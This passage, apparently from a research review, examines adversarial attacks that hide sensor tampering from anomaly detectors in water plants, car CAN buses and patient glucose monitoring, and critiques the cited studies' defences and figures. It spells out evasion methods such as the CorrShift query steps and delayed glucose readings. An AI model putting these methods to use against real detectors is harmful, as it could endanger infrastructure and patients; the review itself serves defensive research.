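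Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, required the false readings to fit the physical process and to be ready in real time. Their main target was an autoencoder, tested on a simulated water network with 43 sensors and on WADI, a real water distribution testbed with 82. These are the shares of attacked time steps that it detected when the attacker could falsify every sensor:

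| Data | No concealment | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network | 60% | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| WADI | 68% | 7% | 7% | 31% |

Replay works at least as well as the other attacks here, but the attacker must replay readings from nearly all the sensors. On the simulated network, replaying only some of them raised more alarms than no concealment, because the old readings were inconsistent with current readings from the other sensors. The white-box attack worked with far fewer sensors, cutting detection on WADI from 68% to 12% by altering readings from four of the 82.

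The black-box attack is more worrying for a defender because it needs only recordings of normal operation. A neural network learns from these to make abnormal readings look normal, without queries to the detector or a surrogate of it. Sixteen hours of recordings were enough to cut detection on WADI to 24%. An attacker who could read and change only the sensors of one local controller still cut it to 45%. False readings made this way took about five milliseconds each to compute and also got past LSTM and CNN detectors. In a live test at WADI, the detector caught four out of five physical manipulations, but none when the attack was used to conceal them.

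Erba and colleagues say that adversarial training doesn't apply to their detector, because the defender has no examples of attacks to train on. That claim is too broad for detectors built on prediction, where the true next reading can serve as the target, as it did for Madabhushi and Dewri. But Madabhushi and Dewri's training teaches a network not to follow obvious surges, and it may do nothing against readings designed to look normal. If an attacker controls every sensor, no detector that uses only the readings can distinguish well-forged readings from normal ones.

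### When evasion undoes the damage

Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, reached a much more hopeful conclusion. With full knowledge of the detector, they tried to disguise 18 of the SWaT attacks that relied on false sensor readings. In one attack, a sensor reports too high a water level, so the controller drains the tank until it runs too low. When the detector modelled only that sensor, their search found false readings that kept the reported level high without causing an alarm. When they added a second signal to the model, the search changed the readings so much that the tank would no longer have run low. With changes limited to 0.05, the search failed in every experiment.

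Zizzo's and Erba's attackers feed false readings to the detector while the physical attack continues. Kravchik and Shabtai instead assume that the attacker has compromised the sensor itself, so the controller and the detector receive the same signal. A false reading that looks normal to the detector then often fails to mislead the controller. Where an operator connects the detector may therefore matter more than which network the detector uses.

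However, their result is weaker evidence than it looks. The published search lowers the alarm score and keeps readings within a valid range, but it doesn't reward readings that preserve the damage. A search that did might have found a reading that avoided the alarm and still caused the damage. The search also used gradient steps, which Zizzo's team later found unreliable on this kind of detector, although it did adapt the step size. They worked from recorded data, so they couldn't check what the plant would have done.

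The household surges resemble Kravchik and Shabtai's case, because the meter measures the same demand that strains the grid. To avoid the alarm, the attacker must make each home's surge smaller or slower and use more homes. A 30-megawatt surge takes 2,500 homes at 12 kilowatts each, or 15,000 at 2 kilowatts. Madabhushi and Dewri's training examples start at 4 kilowatts, and they acknowledge that small, frequent additions remain especially hard to detect.

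## Water treatment and vehicle networks: detectors trained on labelled attacks

Erba's team ruled out adversarial training for their water-plant detector because the defender has no attacks to train on. Researchers can instead stage attacks on a test plant or a car, label each reading as normal or attack, and train an ordinary classifier on the labelled readings.

A disguised attack keeps its "attack" label, but the developers must decide whether to label tampered normal readings "normal" or "attack". They can also leave the detector unchanged and train a second one to recognise tampered inputs.

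### How the saliency method picks readings

In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025), Mustafa, Khan and colleagues trained classifiers for SWaT, the scaled-down water treatment plant that Zizzo's team also used. They altered the readings with the Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA), which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues designed for images. Unlike FGSM and PGD, JSMA changes only a few readings, one at a time, which suits an attacker who controls only some of the sensors.

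Let F_t be the network's score for the class the attacker wants, here "normal", and let the other F_k be its scores for the remaining classes. The saliency of reading i is

S_i = (∂F_t/∂x_i) · | Σ ∂F_k/∂x_i |, summed over the other classes k

provided that raising the reading raises the target score and lowers the others in total. Otherwise the saliency is zero. The attack raises the reading with the highest saliency by a small step, computes the saliencies again, and continues until the label changes or it has altered as many readings as it may.

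Suppose that one more unit of tank level raises the "normal" score by 0.4 and lowers the "attack" score by 0.5. Its saliency is the product of the two changes, 0.2. If a flow reading raises the "normal" score by 0.6 but lowers the "attack" score by only 0.1, its saliency is 0.06, so the attack changes the tank level first. A pressure reading that raises both scores has a saliency of zero. Mustafa and colleagues cite work on images in which the attack succeeded 97% of the time while changing about 4% of the inputs. In SWaT, which has 51 signals, 4% would be about two signals.

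### What 95% accuracy means at the water plant

SWaT has two recordings, each with one row of readings per second. The first contains 410,400 rows of normal operation. The second contains 449,919 rows, including 53,900 from the 36 staged attacks. Mustafa's team altered rows from the second recording with JSMA, using a small neural network to compute the changes. They added the 112,480 altered rows to the normal recording and used the combined data to train three classifiers built from decision trees. They then tested the classifiers on the original second recording.

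| Classifier | Accuracy | Attack rows caught (of 53,900) | False alarms (of 396,019 normal rows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 88% | 0 | 0 |
| Single decision tree, worst result | 88% | 46 | 84 |
| Single decision tree, best result | 95% | 31,973 | 65 |
| Gradient boosting, best result | 95% | 34,060 | 0 |

The random forest never raised an alarm, yet it was 88% accurate because 88% of the rows are normal. Gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small trees, achieved the 95% accuracy. It raised no false alarms but missed 37% of the attack rows. The published F1 of 0.97 is calculated with "normal" as the positive class. With "attack" as the positive class, it would be 0.77. An operator still couldn't tell from this score how many of the 36 attacks were detected, because the attacks varied in length and a few long ones could account for most of the attack rows.

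Mustafa and colleagues describe the test data as real attacks that they kept out of training. But they trained on altered rows from the same recording and tested on the whole recording, so the test set included the original of every altered row. JSMA changes only a few readings per row, so this is close to testing on the training data. They could have checked whether the method generalises to new attacks on the plant by altering rows from some of the attacks and testing on the others. They also didn't train a classifier on unaltered attack rows for comparison, so the adversarial changes may have contributed nothing.

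The labels are also uncertain. There are a quarter as many altered rows as rows in the second recording, and more than twice as many as attack rows in it, so most of them may originally have been normal. If those rows were labelled "attack", the classifiers mainly learned to recognise tampering with normal data.

This experiment provides no evidence that the retrained classifiers resist adversarial methods, because Mustafa's team didn't attack them with JSMA or any other method. The team report that tampering significantly lowered the original detector's detection rate, but they give no figure.

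### Attacks on a car's internal network

In *CANEDERLI*, Marchiori and Conti (2024) attacked their detectors after hardening them. The detectors monitor the Controller Area Network (CAN) bus, the shared line over which a car's electronic units exchange messages. Each message has an identifier and up to eight bytes of data. If two units transmit at once, the message with the lower identifier goes first. The bus doesn't verify the sender, so a device on the diagnostic port can pose as any unit.

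The data came from a Hyundai, a Kia and a Chevrolet, and covered three attacks on each. Flooding blocks the bus with high-priority messages, fuzzing sends random identifiers, and a malfunction attack overwrites the data in chosen messages. Marchiori and Conti trained a feed-forward network, a CNN and an LSTM for each car, nine detectors in all. They attacked each detector with FGSM, BIM, PGD and a randomised version of FGSM at budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, then tried every set of tampered messages on all nine.

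They also hardened the detectors in two ways. One was fine-tuning on adversarial examples. The other, their own adaptive online training, alternates between clean messages and fresh attacks on the current weights, with a budget that grows as training proceeds. These are the average F1 scores:

| Network | Training | No attack | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | ordinary | 0.997 | 0.257 | 0.253 | 0.246 |
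| | fine-tuned | 0.376 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.679 |
| | online | 0.991 | 0.936 | 0.796 | 0.671 |
| CNN | ordinary | 0.996 | 0.462 | 0.440 | 0.374 |
| | fine-tuned | 0.559 | 0.997 | 0.782 | 0.692 |
| | online | 0.996 | 0.880 | 0.741 | 0.621 |
| LSTM | ordinary | 0.997 | 0.254 | 0.294 | 0.283 |
| | fine-tuned | 0.367 | 0.963 | 0.804 | 0.661 |
| | online | 0.998 | 0.941 | 0.808 | 0.673 |

A white-box attacker has the detector and data from the same car. A grey-box attacker has only one of these. A black-box attacker has neither and works from a different network trained on data from a different car. The attacks reduced two of the three ordinary networks to a score of about 0.25, which is what random guessing would score on four classes of equal size.

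The fine-tuned networks did far better on tampered messages than on clean ones, so an attacker could defeat the fine-tuned feed-forward network by not tampering. Its worst-case F1 is therefore at most 0.376. Marchiori and Conti reject fine-tuning for this reason. Online training avoids the problem and scores nearly as high as fine-tuning under attack.

But after hardening, the attackers who know the most do the least damage. One likely reason is that the test used stored examples. In the code published with *On The Impact of Adversarial Training and Transferability on CAN Intrusion Detection* (2024), the attack script runs once on the original detectors and saves the results to files. If the final test reused those files, the "white-box" attacker had access only to the old detector, and the 0.94 result is weak evidence of how the new one would perform under attack.

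The black-box scores have a different problem. The tampered messages in that test came from another car, whose traffic the detector had never encountered, so it might have misclassified many of them even without tampering. The grey-box scores support this explanation. Half of the grey-box pairings change only the network and half change only the car. For the online-trained LSTM, the grey-box score of 0.808 is almost exactly halfway between 0.941 and 0.673, and the scores for the other two networks are within 0.01 of halfway. We would expect this if changing the car caused the whole drop and changing the network made no difference. Marchiori and Conti don't report how the detectors did on clean messages from other cars, which would have settled the question.

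The paper reports only averages for its 972 combinations of attack and victim, so we can't tell which surrogate network works best against each victim. FGSM and PGD did the most damage to the ordinary detectors, whose black-box F1 scores averaged 0.251 and 0.265 under those attacks, compared with 0.356 under BIM. The training used all four attack methods, so the hardened detectors were never tested against an unfamiliar one.

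The equal class sizes also hide the number of false alarms. A detector that mislabels one normal message in 200 would look excellent in this test, but on a real bus, where nearly all messages are normal, it would raise about five false alarms per thousand messages.

In the Milan master's thesis *Adapt or Get Schooled*, Viti (2026) found conceptual and practical problems in the online training and rebuilt it. One visible problem is the formula for the growing budget, which divides the current epoch number (an epoch is one pass through the data) by the number of batches. With 300 batches and 30 epochs, the budget would stop at a tenth of its intended maximum. Viti also tried computing the adversarial examples on a separate "teacher" network. Both methods made detectors more robust to white-box and grey-box attacks without necessarily reducing accuracy, but the gain depended heavily on the network,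 the dataset and the settings. Some hardened detectors may also be better surrogates for attacking other detectors. Viti left black-box tests for future work.

### Attacking industrial detectors from outside

*FEVA-ICS* (Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues, June 2026) reports black-box tests of 14 industrial detectors, most trained on SWaT and the rest on a simulated water network. The attacker can change sensor readings but not the commands to pumps and valves, and sees only whether the detector raises an alarm.

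Their query attack, CorrShift, treats a minute of SWaT data at a time:

1. Pick one signal and shift it upwards for the whole minute by 1% of its range.
2. Shift the signals that usually rise with it upwards too, and those that usually fall when it rises downwards.
3. Clip everything to valid values and query the detector.
4. Repeat with each of the other signals as the starting point, and keep the version that causes the most wrong answers.

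This takes at most 51 queries for each minute of data. An attacker who sent them to the plant's own detector would probably raise alarms during the search, so the attack is more practical with a private copy of the detector.

Only two of the 14 detectors were hardened, and Ghosh and colleagues don't describe how. Here they are beside their ordinary versions, along with a neural network that smooths its input:

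| Detector | Accuracy, clean → attacked | Attack rows caught, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, SWaT | 84% → 50% | 85% → 0% |
| The same, hardened | 84% → 0% | 85% → 0% |
| Decision tree, simulated network | 68% → 0.2% | 51% → 0% |
| The same, hardened | 67% → 26% | 59% → 37% |
| Neural network with smoothing, SWaT | 98% → 67% | 85% → 98% |

Hardening helped the decision tree somewhat, although 95% of its alarms under attack were false. Its reported accuracy, precision and detection rate on clean data are inconsistent with one another, so it is unclear how much hardening hurt its performance on that data. The hardened naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats the signals as independent, did worse under attack than the ordinary one.

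Smoothing without adversarial training did better than either. The smoothed network still caught nearly every attack, but it raised alarms on about 37% of normal rows. A support vector machine flagged every row under attack, which makes it useless, although Ghosh and colleagues also credit it with some robustness.

Nine of the 14 detectors classified fewer than 4% of rows correctly under CorrShift, and several classified none correctly. In these detectors, shifts of about 1% hid every attack row and set off an alarm on every normal row. Such a complete failure is surprising for a CNN with a clean accuracy of 99.7%, and it deserves an independent check.

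The surrogate attack first estimates the detector's window length from queries. It then trains up to three networks to imitate the detector, stopping when one agrees with the detector more than 95% of the time, and runs FGSM or PGD on the best one. CorrShift usually did more damage, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute to its direct feedback from the detector. However, the surrogate attack could change attack rows by only 0.001, about a tenth of what CorrShift could, so it had much less room to hide an attack. Even so, FGSM cut the share of attack rows that a random forest caught from 98% to 71%.

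Ghosh and colleagues also tested examples computed on one detector against another. CorrShift examples computed on a deep neural network changed 90% of a random forest's answers, and FGSM examples changed 51%. With either attack, examples computed on a decision tree changed only 12.14% of a CNN's answers, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer badly between detectors that use windows and detectors that use single rows. But 12.14% is also the share of attack rows in this data. The CNN had been almost perfect, so it most likely still labelled normal rows correctly but now labelled every attack row normal, which would mean the transferred examples hid every attack.

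### A second detector for tampered inputs

In 2025, Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues at the University of Málaga took the other approach, leaving the anomaly detectors unhardened. *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS* used records from electric-vehicle charging stations and sensor readings from a model clean room. The attacker had the training and test data but not the detectors, and computed four gradient attacks on a surrogate network. The targets were four tree-based classifiers and two neural networks.

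Under PGD with a budget of 0.31, CatBoost, one of the tree-based classifiers, detected 68.5% of anomalies in the charging data, down from 92.1%, and 85.1% in the clean-room data, down from 97.8%. One neural network for the clean room lost only about two percentage points, but it had detected just 58.2% of anomalies before the attack. Trees have no gradients for an attacker to follow, but these results show that an attacker can still fool them by using a neural surrogate.

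Meskini and colleagues then trained separate classifiers to distinguish clean inputs from adversarial ones. A CatBoost classifier trained on two of the attacks, at budgets up to 0.3, had F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.95 on the charging data and 0.99 on the clean-room data, including on attacks it hadn't trained on. Methods that needed no adversarial examples did much worse, with an isolation forest, which looks for unusual inputs, scoring 0.33 to 0.42.

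The unfamiliar attacks closely resembled the familiar ones, though. All four used gradients, and at each budget three of them lowered CatBoost's detection rate on the clean-room data by exactly the same amount. Meskini and colleagues didn't test gradient-free attacks, such as CorrShift, or an attacker who tries to fool both detectors at once. Such an attacker's changes would have to look clean as well as normal.

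### Whether the altered data could exist

An attacker has to send real messages and plausible readings, but a gradient attack treats its input as a list of numbers that can take any value. CorrShift produces more plausible readings than the other attacks because it leaves on/off equipment alone and shifts related signals together. The shift can still reverse from one minute to the next, which would make a reading jump by about 2% of its range. Shifting correlated signals together also only roughly approximates the plant's physics. If the reported inflow to a tank is too high for an hour, the reported level should rise steadily further above the true level, not stay a constant 1% above it. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't model the plant itself.

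Meskini and colleagues kept each value within its valid range and left categories such as the connector type unchanged, but these limits don't keep the values consistent with each other. An attack that separately changes the energy delivered, the fee and the duration in a charging record can produce a fee that doesn't match the energy. Their second detector may have learned to spot such mismatches, which a careful attacker would avoid.

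The problem is more serious on the CAN bus. Marchiori and Conti convert the data in each message to bits, and the attack can turn a 0 into 0.3 or a 1 into 0.7, values that no real message can contain. Rounding them to send the message restores the original bits, so attacks with budgets of 0.3 or less can't change the message's data. Only changes to other features, such as the timing, could survive, and a large change to the identifier could defeat the purpose of the attack. Marchiori and Conti don't report checking whether the tampered messages were valid, so a real attacker may be able to do much less damage than the table suggests.

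Impossible values can also spoil the training. More than half of SWaT's signals describe pumps, valves and other equipment with a few fixed states, and Mustafa's team mention no rule that stopped JSMA from setting a pump to a value between off and on. A classifier could separate such rows from normal operation by looking for these in-between values, which never occur in the original recording. This might be why their random forest, after training on more than 100,000 altered rows, didn't recognise any second of a real attack.

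## Patient monitoring: selecting training data and testing on other attacks

Meskini's second detector learned to recognise tampering from labelled examples. *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) also puts a detector in front of a prediction model, but trains it without labels and only on selected patients' data. Compared with detectors trained on every patient, these detectors caught 16.2% more tampered readings on average under a black-box attack and 3.93% more in the white-box setting. One experiment accounts for more than half of the black-box gain, and the nearest-neighbour detector improved partly by raising many more false alarms.

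In the glucose system, a sensor sends a diabetic patient's glucose reading to a phone by Bluetooth about every five minutes. The phone forwards it to a server, where the detector screens it. If the reading passes, an LSTM forecasts the patient's glucose and the phone recommends an insulin dose for the patient to approve. The attacker intercepts the Bluetooth signal and raises the reading so that the phone recommends insulin the patient doesn't need, which can cause a coma or death. The other two systems predict death and sepsis in intensive care.

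| Data | Altered reading | Range of false values | Patients selected for training | Largest gain in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OhioT1DM (glucose) | glucose sensor | 125–499 mg/dL fasting, 180–499 after meals | 3 of 12 | 27.8% |
| MIMIC (death) | pacemaker rate | 150–200 beats a minute | 889 of 13,000 | 89.8% |
| PhysioNet (sepsis) | heart rate | 120–140 beats a minute | 11,299 of 40,336 | 3.13% |

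Recall is the share of tampered readings that the detector flags. The black-box attack came from URET, a toolkit that tries permitted changes to the input and needs no gradients. The study also used three white-box attacks, including FGSM and PGD. It covers five detectors, but the headline averages come from three. The nearest-neighbour detector (kNN) scores a reading by its distance from the seven closest readings in the training data. A One-Class SVM fits a boundary around the training data. MAD-GAN trains one LSTM to imitate normal data and another to tell the imitations from real data, then uses both to score new readings.

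### How the method chooses patients

The procedure runs before the detector goes into use.

1. Attack the prediction model on each patient's data.
2. Score the impact at each time step as S · (false reading − true reading)², where S is a weight taken from a regression on the patient data.
3. Join the scores into one series per patient.
4. Cluster the patients by the similarity of their series, allowing for shifts in time.
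5. Check how often the attack succeeded on a few patients from each cluster, and label the cluster with the lower success rates "less vulnerable".
6. Train the detector on normal readings from that cluster, with adversarial versions of those patients' data mixed in.

Patients differ a great deal in how easy they are to attack. In *Learning from the Good Ones*, an earlier version of this work, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025) report that after meals, the attack turned a normal glucose forecast into a high one 97.9% of the time for one patient and 44.2% for another. Two of the three patients in the less vulnerable cluster also had the highest ratios of normal to abnormal glucose readings. This suggests why selection might help. A detector trained on patients whose glucose is often high learns to accept high readings like those the attack produces.

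If that is the reason, an operator could pick the patients with the most normal readings without simulating an attack. The impact score is also a questionable measure of vulnerability, because it depends on how far the attack moved the reading and not on how the forecast changed. An attack on a patient whose glucose is already high needs only a small change, so that patient could get a low score. The weight S can't correct this, because each dataset has only one altered variable and S therefore multiplies every patient's score by the same number. The 2025 version scored the change in the forecast and gave more weight to dangerous mistakes, which seems closer to what an operator would want to know.

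### Outlier exposure with and without labels

The adversarial samples in step 6 are meant to provide outlier exposure, a technique that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, introduced for images and text. Their detectors trained on normal data and on a separate collection of outliers, with the loss

loss on normal data + λ · loss on outliers

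where λ sets the weight of the second term. That term penalises the detector for treating an outlier as normal, so the detector becomes stricter about what it accepts. On one set of small photographs, the share of normal pictures that raised a false alarm fell from 34.9% to 9.5%, with the threshold set to catch 95% of anomalies. The outliers had to be varied, though. When the team used pictures distorted with noise, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting new anomalies.

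*ROAST* has no second term. It mixes the adversarial samples into the normal data without labels, and a detector like kNN treats everything in its training data as an example of what to accept. For example, a simplified kNN detector might compare each reading with its single nearest neighbour and raise an alarm when they differ by more than 10. If it has trained on glucose readings of 90, 100 and 110, a false reading of 127 is 17 away from the nearest one and sets off the alarm. If the training data also includes an unlabelled adversarial reading of 125, the same false reading is only 2 away and passes. With seven neighbours, it takes several such samples to produce the same effect.

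Detectors trained on data that contains unlabelled anomalies have this problem too. *IMPACT* (2026) finds that they miss more test anomalies resembling those in the training data, and that the problem grows with the share of anomalies. In *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022) have the detector infer during training which samples are anomalous and apply a separate loss to them. Elnawawy's group wouldn't need to infer this, because they made the adversarial samples themselves.

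According to the paper, training on all patients makes the boundary of what the detector accepts too wide, so it misses attacks, while training only on the less vulnerable patients makes the boundary too narrow and raises false alarms. The adversarial samples are meant to widen the narrow boundary part of the way. If this is right, the gain in recall comes from the choice of patients, and adding the adversarial samples loses some of that gain but reduces false alarms. Adding clean readings from a few of the excluded patients could also widen the boundary, without teaching the detector to accept attacks.

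### The gains by detector

The 16.2% is an average over nine experiments, with three detectors on each of three datasets. It is a relative gain, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.58 would count as 16%. The One-Class SVM gained 89.8% on the MIMIC data, and the other eight experiments averaged about 7%. MAD-GAN gained nothing on the glucose and MIMIC data. On the glucose data its recall was already 1, and its precision was similar whichever patients it trained on. A detector that flagged nearly everything would show the same pattern.

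Elnawawy and colleagues suggest that recall improves more when the two clusters of patients are further apart. They base this on the best result from each of three datasets, but the distances aren't comparable between datasets because they depend on the units of the altered reading and on S. The range of false values may better explain the differences in improvement. A pacemaker rate of 150 to 200 is unusual, while a heart rate of 120 to 140 is common among very ill patients and therefore hard to distinguish from a real reading.

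Precision fell in only one of the nine experiments, for kNN on the glucose data, from 0.594 to 0.565. The drop was small, but because recall also rose, the new detector raised 44% more false alarms. For every 100 tampered readings that the ordinary detector caught, it raised about 68 false alarms. On the same data, the new detector caught 128 and raised about 98 false alarms.

The white-box average of 3.93% comes from three results on the glucose data: 9.90% for kNN, 1.88% for the One-Class SVM, and a third result of zero. The 1.88% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). Under FGSM, kNN's precision fell from 0.6005 to 0.3932. Where the ordinary detector caught 100 tampered readings and raised about 67 false alarms, the new one caught 110 and raised about 170 false alarms, so most of its alarms were false.

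These false alarms are more serious because both kNN and the One-Class SVM ran with a setting that assumes half of the training data are anomalous. For kNN, this puts the threshold at the median training score, so a detector trained on clean data flags about half of the clean readings that resemble it. With a reading every five minutes, that is about 144 false alarms a day for a patient who is not under attack. If the ordinary glucose detector flagged half of the clean readings, a 44% increase would raise that to nearly three-quarters. Flagging readings at random at that rate would also catch nearly three-quarters of the attacks.

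Part of the gain in recall may therefore come from flagging more readings of every kind. One could test this by comparing the two detectors' recall with their thresholds set to give the same number of false alarms. Elnawawy and colleagues argue that patients and hospital staff already cope with false alarms, whereas a missed attack can be fatal. That is reasonable for a few alarms a day, but a patient who gets over a hundred a day would probably stop checking them.

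Training on fewer patients also cut training time by 88.3% on average, not counting the time needed to choose the patients. On the glucose data, choosing them involved simulating the attack, which took about 25 minutes per patient, or five hours for all 12. Training on fewer patients then saved 22 minutes for MAD-GAN and seven for the One-Class SVM. On the other two datasets, the published times for simulation and clustering also add up to more than the training time saved.

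### Separating the two changes

The 16.2% comes from comparing an ordinary detector, trained on clean data from all patients, with a new one trained on the less vulnerable patients and on adversarial samples. To isolate the effect of choosing patients, the team also trained detectors on the more vulnerable patients and on patients drawn at random, adding adversarial samples to both. The less vulnerable group still gave the highest recall, so the choice of patients seems to matter. On the glucose data, the random groups in the 2025 version had three patients each, the same number as the selected group, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference there.

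It also seems to help patients whose data the detector never trained on. In *Learning from the Good Ones*, detection rates for the more vulnerable patients were similar to those for patients in the training group.

The effect of the adversarial samples is less clear. The 2025 version presents selection alone, without outlier exposure, and reports that kNN's recall on the glucose data rose by 27.5% and its precision fell by 5%. The later figures, with outlier exposure, are 27.8% and 4.97%. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the adversarial samples made almost no difference. However, the kNN software listed in 2025 needs labelled examples of both classes, so that detector was probably trained on attacks too. The One-Class SVM's gain in precision was also nearly the same in both versions (7.5% and 7.46%), even though its settings had changed. Such similar results from different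 set-ups are surprising, and they make comparing the two versions a poor test of what outlier exposure adds.

### Choosing patients with one attack and facing another

A patient who is hard to attack with one method might be easy to attack with another. Elnawawy and colleagues therefore chose the training patients using one attack and tested the resulting detector on a different one. Recall averaged about 0.73 when the two attacks were the same and about 0.71 when they differed. PGD was harder to detect, with a recall of 0.65 when it was also used to choose the patients and 0.62 when it was not.

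The choice of patients therefore carries over well between these attacks. This is less surprising if vulnerability mostly reflects how often a patient's readings are high regardless of the attack, since different attacks would then pick out mostly the same people. The loss of 0.02 is small in absolute terms, but it could cancel most of the average white-box gain, which is 3.93%, or less than 0.03 at a recall of about 0.7. Whether selection is still worthwhile with a mismatched attack depends on how much an ordinary detector would have caught.

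The test shows less about the trained detector, because its training data contained adversarial samples. If these came from the attack used in the test, the detector had already trained on that attack, regardless of how the team chose the patients. If they came from the attack used to choose the patients, the 0.71 measures detection of an attack the detector had not trained on, though one that altered the same reading to mislead the same prediction model.

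None of these attackers knew about the detector or adapted to it. "White-box" here means access to the prediction model, so even the PGD attack was not designed to evade the detector. An attacker who did know about it could copy a real rise in glucose from an earlier meal. If that meal was in the training data, each false reading on its own would be very close to a real one, and kNN would give it a low anomaly score.

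The attacker could also change only one variable per dataset. Someone who could falsify heart rate and blood pressure together could keep them consistent, leaving the detector fewer inconsistencies to detect. The white-box averages are based on the glucose data, where the detector was trained on three patients and tested on only 12, so a different 12 patients could give quite different results.

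## Attacks that shift timing, and a detector with a guarantee

Elnawawy's attacker falsified a patient's glucose readings. An attacker could instead delay accurate readings. If glucose is rising by 3 mg/dL a minute after a meal and someone delays the sensor's signal by 15 minutes, each reading is 45 mg/dL too low, but the curve looks natural because it is the patient's real curve. A budget of 10 mg/dL per reading excludes this attack, and raising the budget to 45 to include it also allows jagged curves that any doctor would reject.

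An attacker can delay readings by a constant amount without gradients, queries or knowledge of future readings. The delay gives each moment a single false value, so it meets Su and colleagues' consistency requirement. The replays that Erba's team tried on water plants are much longer delays of the same kind. Timing can also drift without an attacker. S and Bhadra (2025), in *Warping Resilient Robust Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series*, built a detector that corrects for such drift. Its F1 was up to 7% higher than the best of eight other detectors.

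### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping (DTW) measures how different two series are after allowing for shifts in timing. It pairs the readings of one series with those of the other, keeping both in order but letting one reading pair with several. The DTW distance is the sum of the differences over all the pairs, for whichever pairing makes that sum smallest. There is no need to try every pairing, because the lowest cost of matching the first i readings of X with the first j readings of Z follows from three earlier costs:

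C(i, j) = |Xᵢ − Zⱼ| + min( C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1) )

Take X = (1, 6, 2, 1) and a copy delayed by one step, Z = (1, 1, 6, 2). With X down the side and Z along the top, the costs are:

| | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| **6** | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| **2** | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| **1** | 6 | 6 | 9 | 1 |

The last cell is the DTW distance, 1. The best pairing matches the first reading of X with both 1s in Z, then 6 with 6 and 2 with 2. Only the final reading of X is paired with a different value, which adds 1. Comparing the series step by step instead gives a distance of 0 + 5 + 4 + 1 = 10.

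The series (2, 5, 3, 0) differs from X by 1 at every reading, and its distance from X is 4 under both measures. This jitter is therefore a smaller change than the delay under the step-by-step distance (4 against 10) but a larger one under DTW (4 against 1).

The DTW distance is never larger than the step-by-step distance, because it is the smallest distance over all allowed pairings of the readings, and pairing them step by step is always allowed. The changes within a DTW distance of 5 therefore include every change within a step-by-step distance of 5, plus many warped versions of the series.

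### An attack along a random pairing

Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, used this larger set to attack classifiers and then to train them. They argue that ordinary attacks can produce misleading training data. In one set of motion recordings, some recordings of different activities were within a distance of 2 of each other, but PGD and FGSM needed a budget of at least 2 to fool the network on more than 70% of recordings. An altered recording could therefore belong to another class, and the classifier would be trained on the wrong label.

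An attack that recomputed the best pairing at every step would be slow, since the cost grows with the square of the series' length. Belkhouja and colleagues fix a random pairing P at the start instead. The distance along P is never less than the DTW distance, so keeping it small keeps the DTW distance small too. The attack uses gradient descent, for up to 5,000 steps, to minimise

classification loss + α₁ · (distance along P) − α₂ · (step-by-step distance)

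The first term pushes the network towards a class the attacker chooses. The last term favours examples that are far from the original when the two are compared step by step, a region ordinary attacks don't search. Different random pairings produce different examples from the same recording.

The objective penalises distance, but the published algorithm doesn't take a budget as an input, whereas FGSM and PGD had budgets below 1. The warped examples may therefore have changed the series more, as well as in a different way.

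### Ordinary training against warped examples, and the reverse

Adversarial training with FGSM or PGD gave little protection against warped examples. Belkhouja and colleagues tested this on LSTMs that the attacker could neither inspect nor query. The last three columns give the share of warped examples that the network assigned to the attacker's class:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary LSTM | Ordinary LSTM fooled | PGD-trained | FGSM-trained |
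|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 26% | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Epilepsy | 61% | 89% | 75% | 75% |
| Finger gestures | 74% | 98% | 91% | 91% |
| Heartbeat | 73% | 65% | 55% | 54% |
| Racket sports | 86% | 91% | 85% | 85% |

On average, PGD training cut the attack's success rate from 88% to 80%. With transformers, the rate fell from 83% to 76%. The first row looks odd because the LSTM gave the correct class for only 26% of clean recordings but the attacker's class for 97% of warped ones. Small changes computed on another network rarely work that well, so the warping may have made the recordings actually resemble the attacker's class.

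In the reverse direction, a CNN trained on warped examples correctly classified nearly all the FGSM and PGD examples on almost every dataset. However, the test used stored examples that had fooled the original CNN and included no fresh attacks on the trained one. Training also needed some examples that stayed close to the originals at each time step. The network did worst when α₂ was always above zero, which pushed every training example away from its original.

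The table below compares this training with a simpler method that drops random readings and stretches what is left back to full length.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy: no hardening | Clean: trained on warped attacks | Warped attacks: trained on random warps | Warped attacks: trained on warped attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 40% | 42% | 29% | 82% |
| Epilepsy | 95% | 98% | 26% | 96% |
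| Finger gestures | 94% | 96% | 43% | 99% |
| Heartbeat | 70% | 75% | 20% | 96% |
| Racket sports | 86% | 86% | 52% | 92% |

Random warps were a poor substitute for calculated ones. Training on warped attacks also did not reduce clean accuracy. But the results in the last column are implausibly good. The trained network classified 96% of attacked heartbeats correctly and only 75% of clean ones, although an attacker could have held it to 75% by changing nothing. The attacks were most likely calculated against the original network. The trained network may also have learned to spot traces of the attack. The heartbeat data has only two classes, so a network that detects a push towards "abnormal" can correctly answer "normal".

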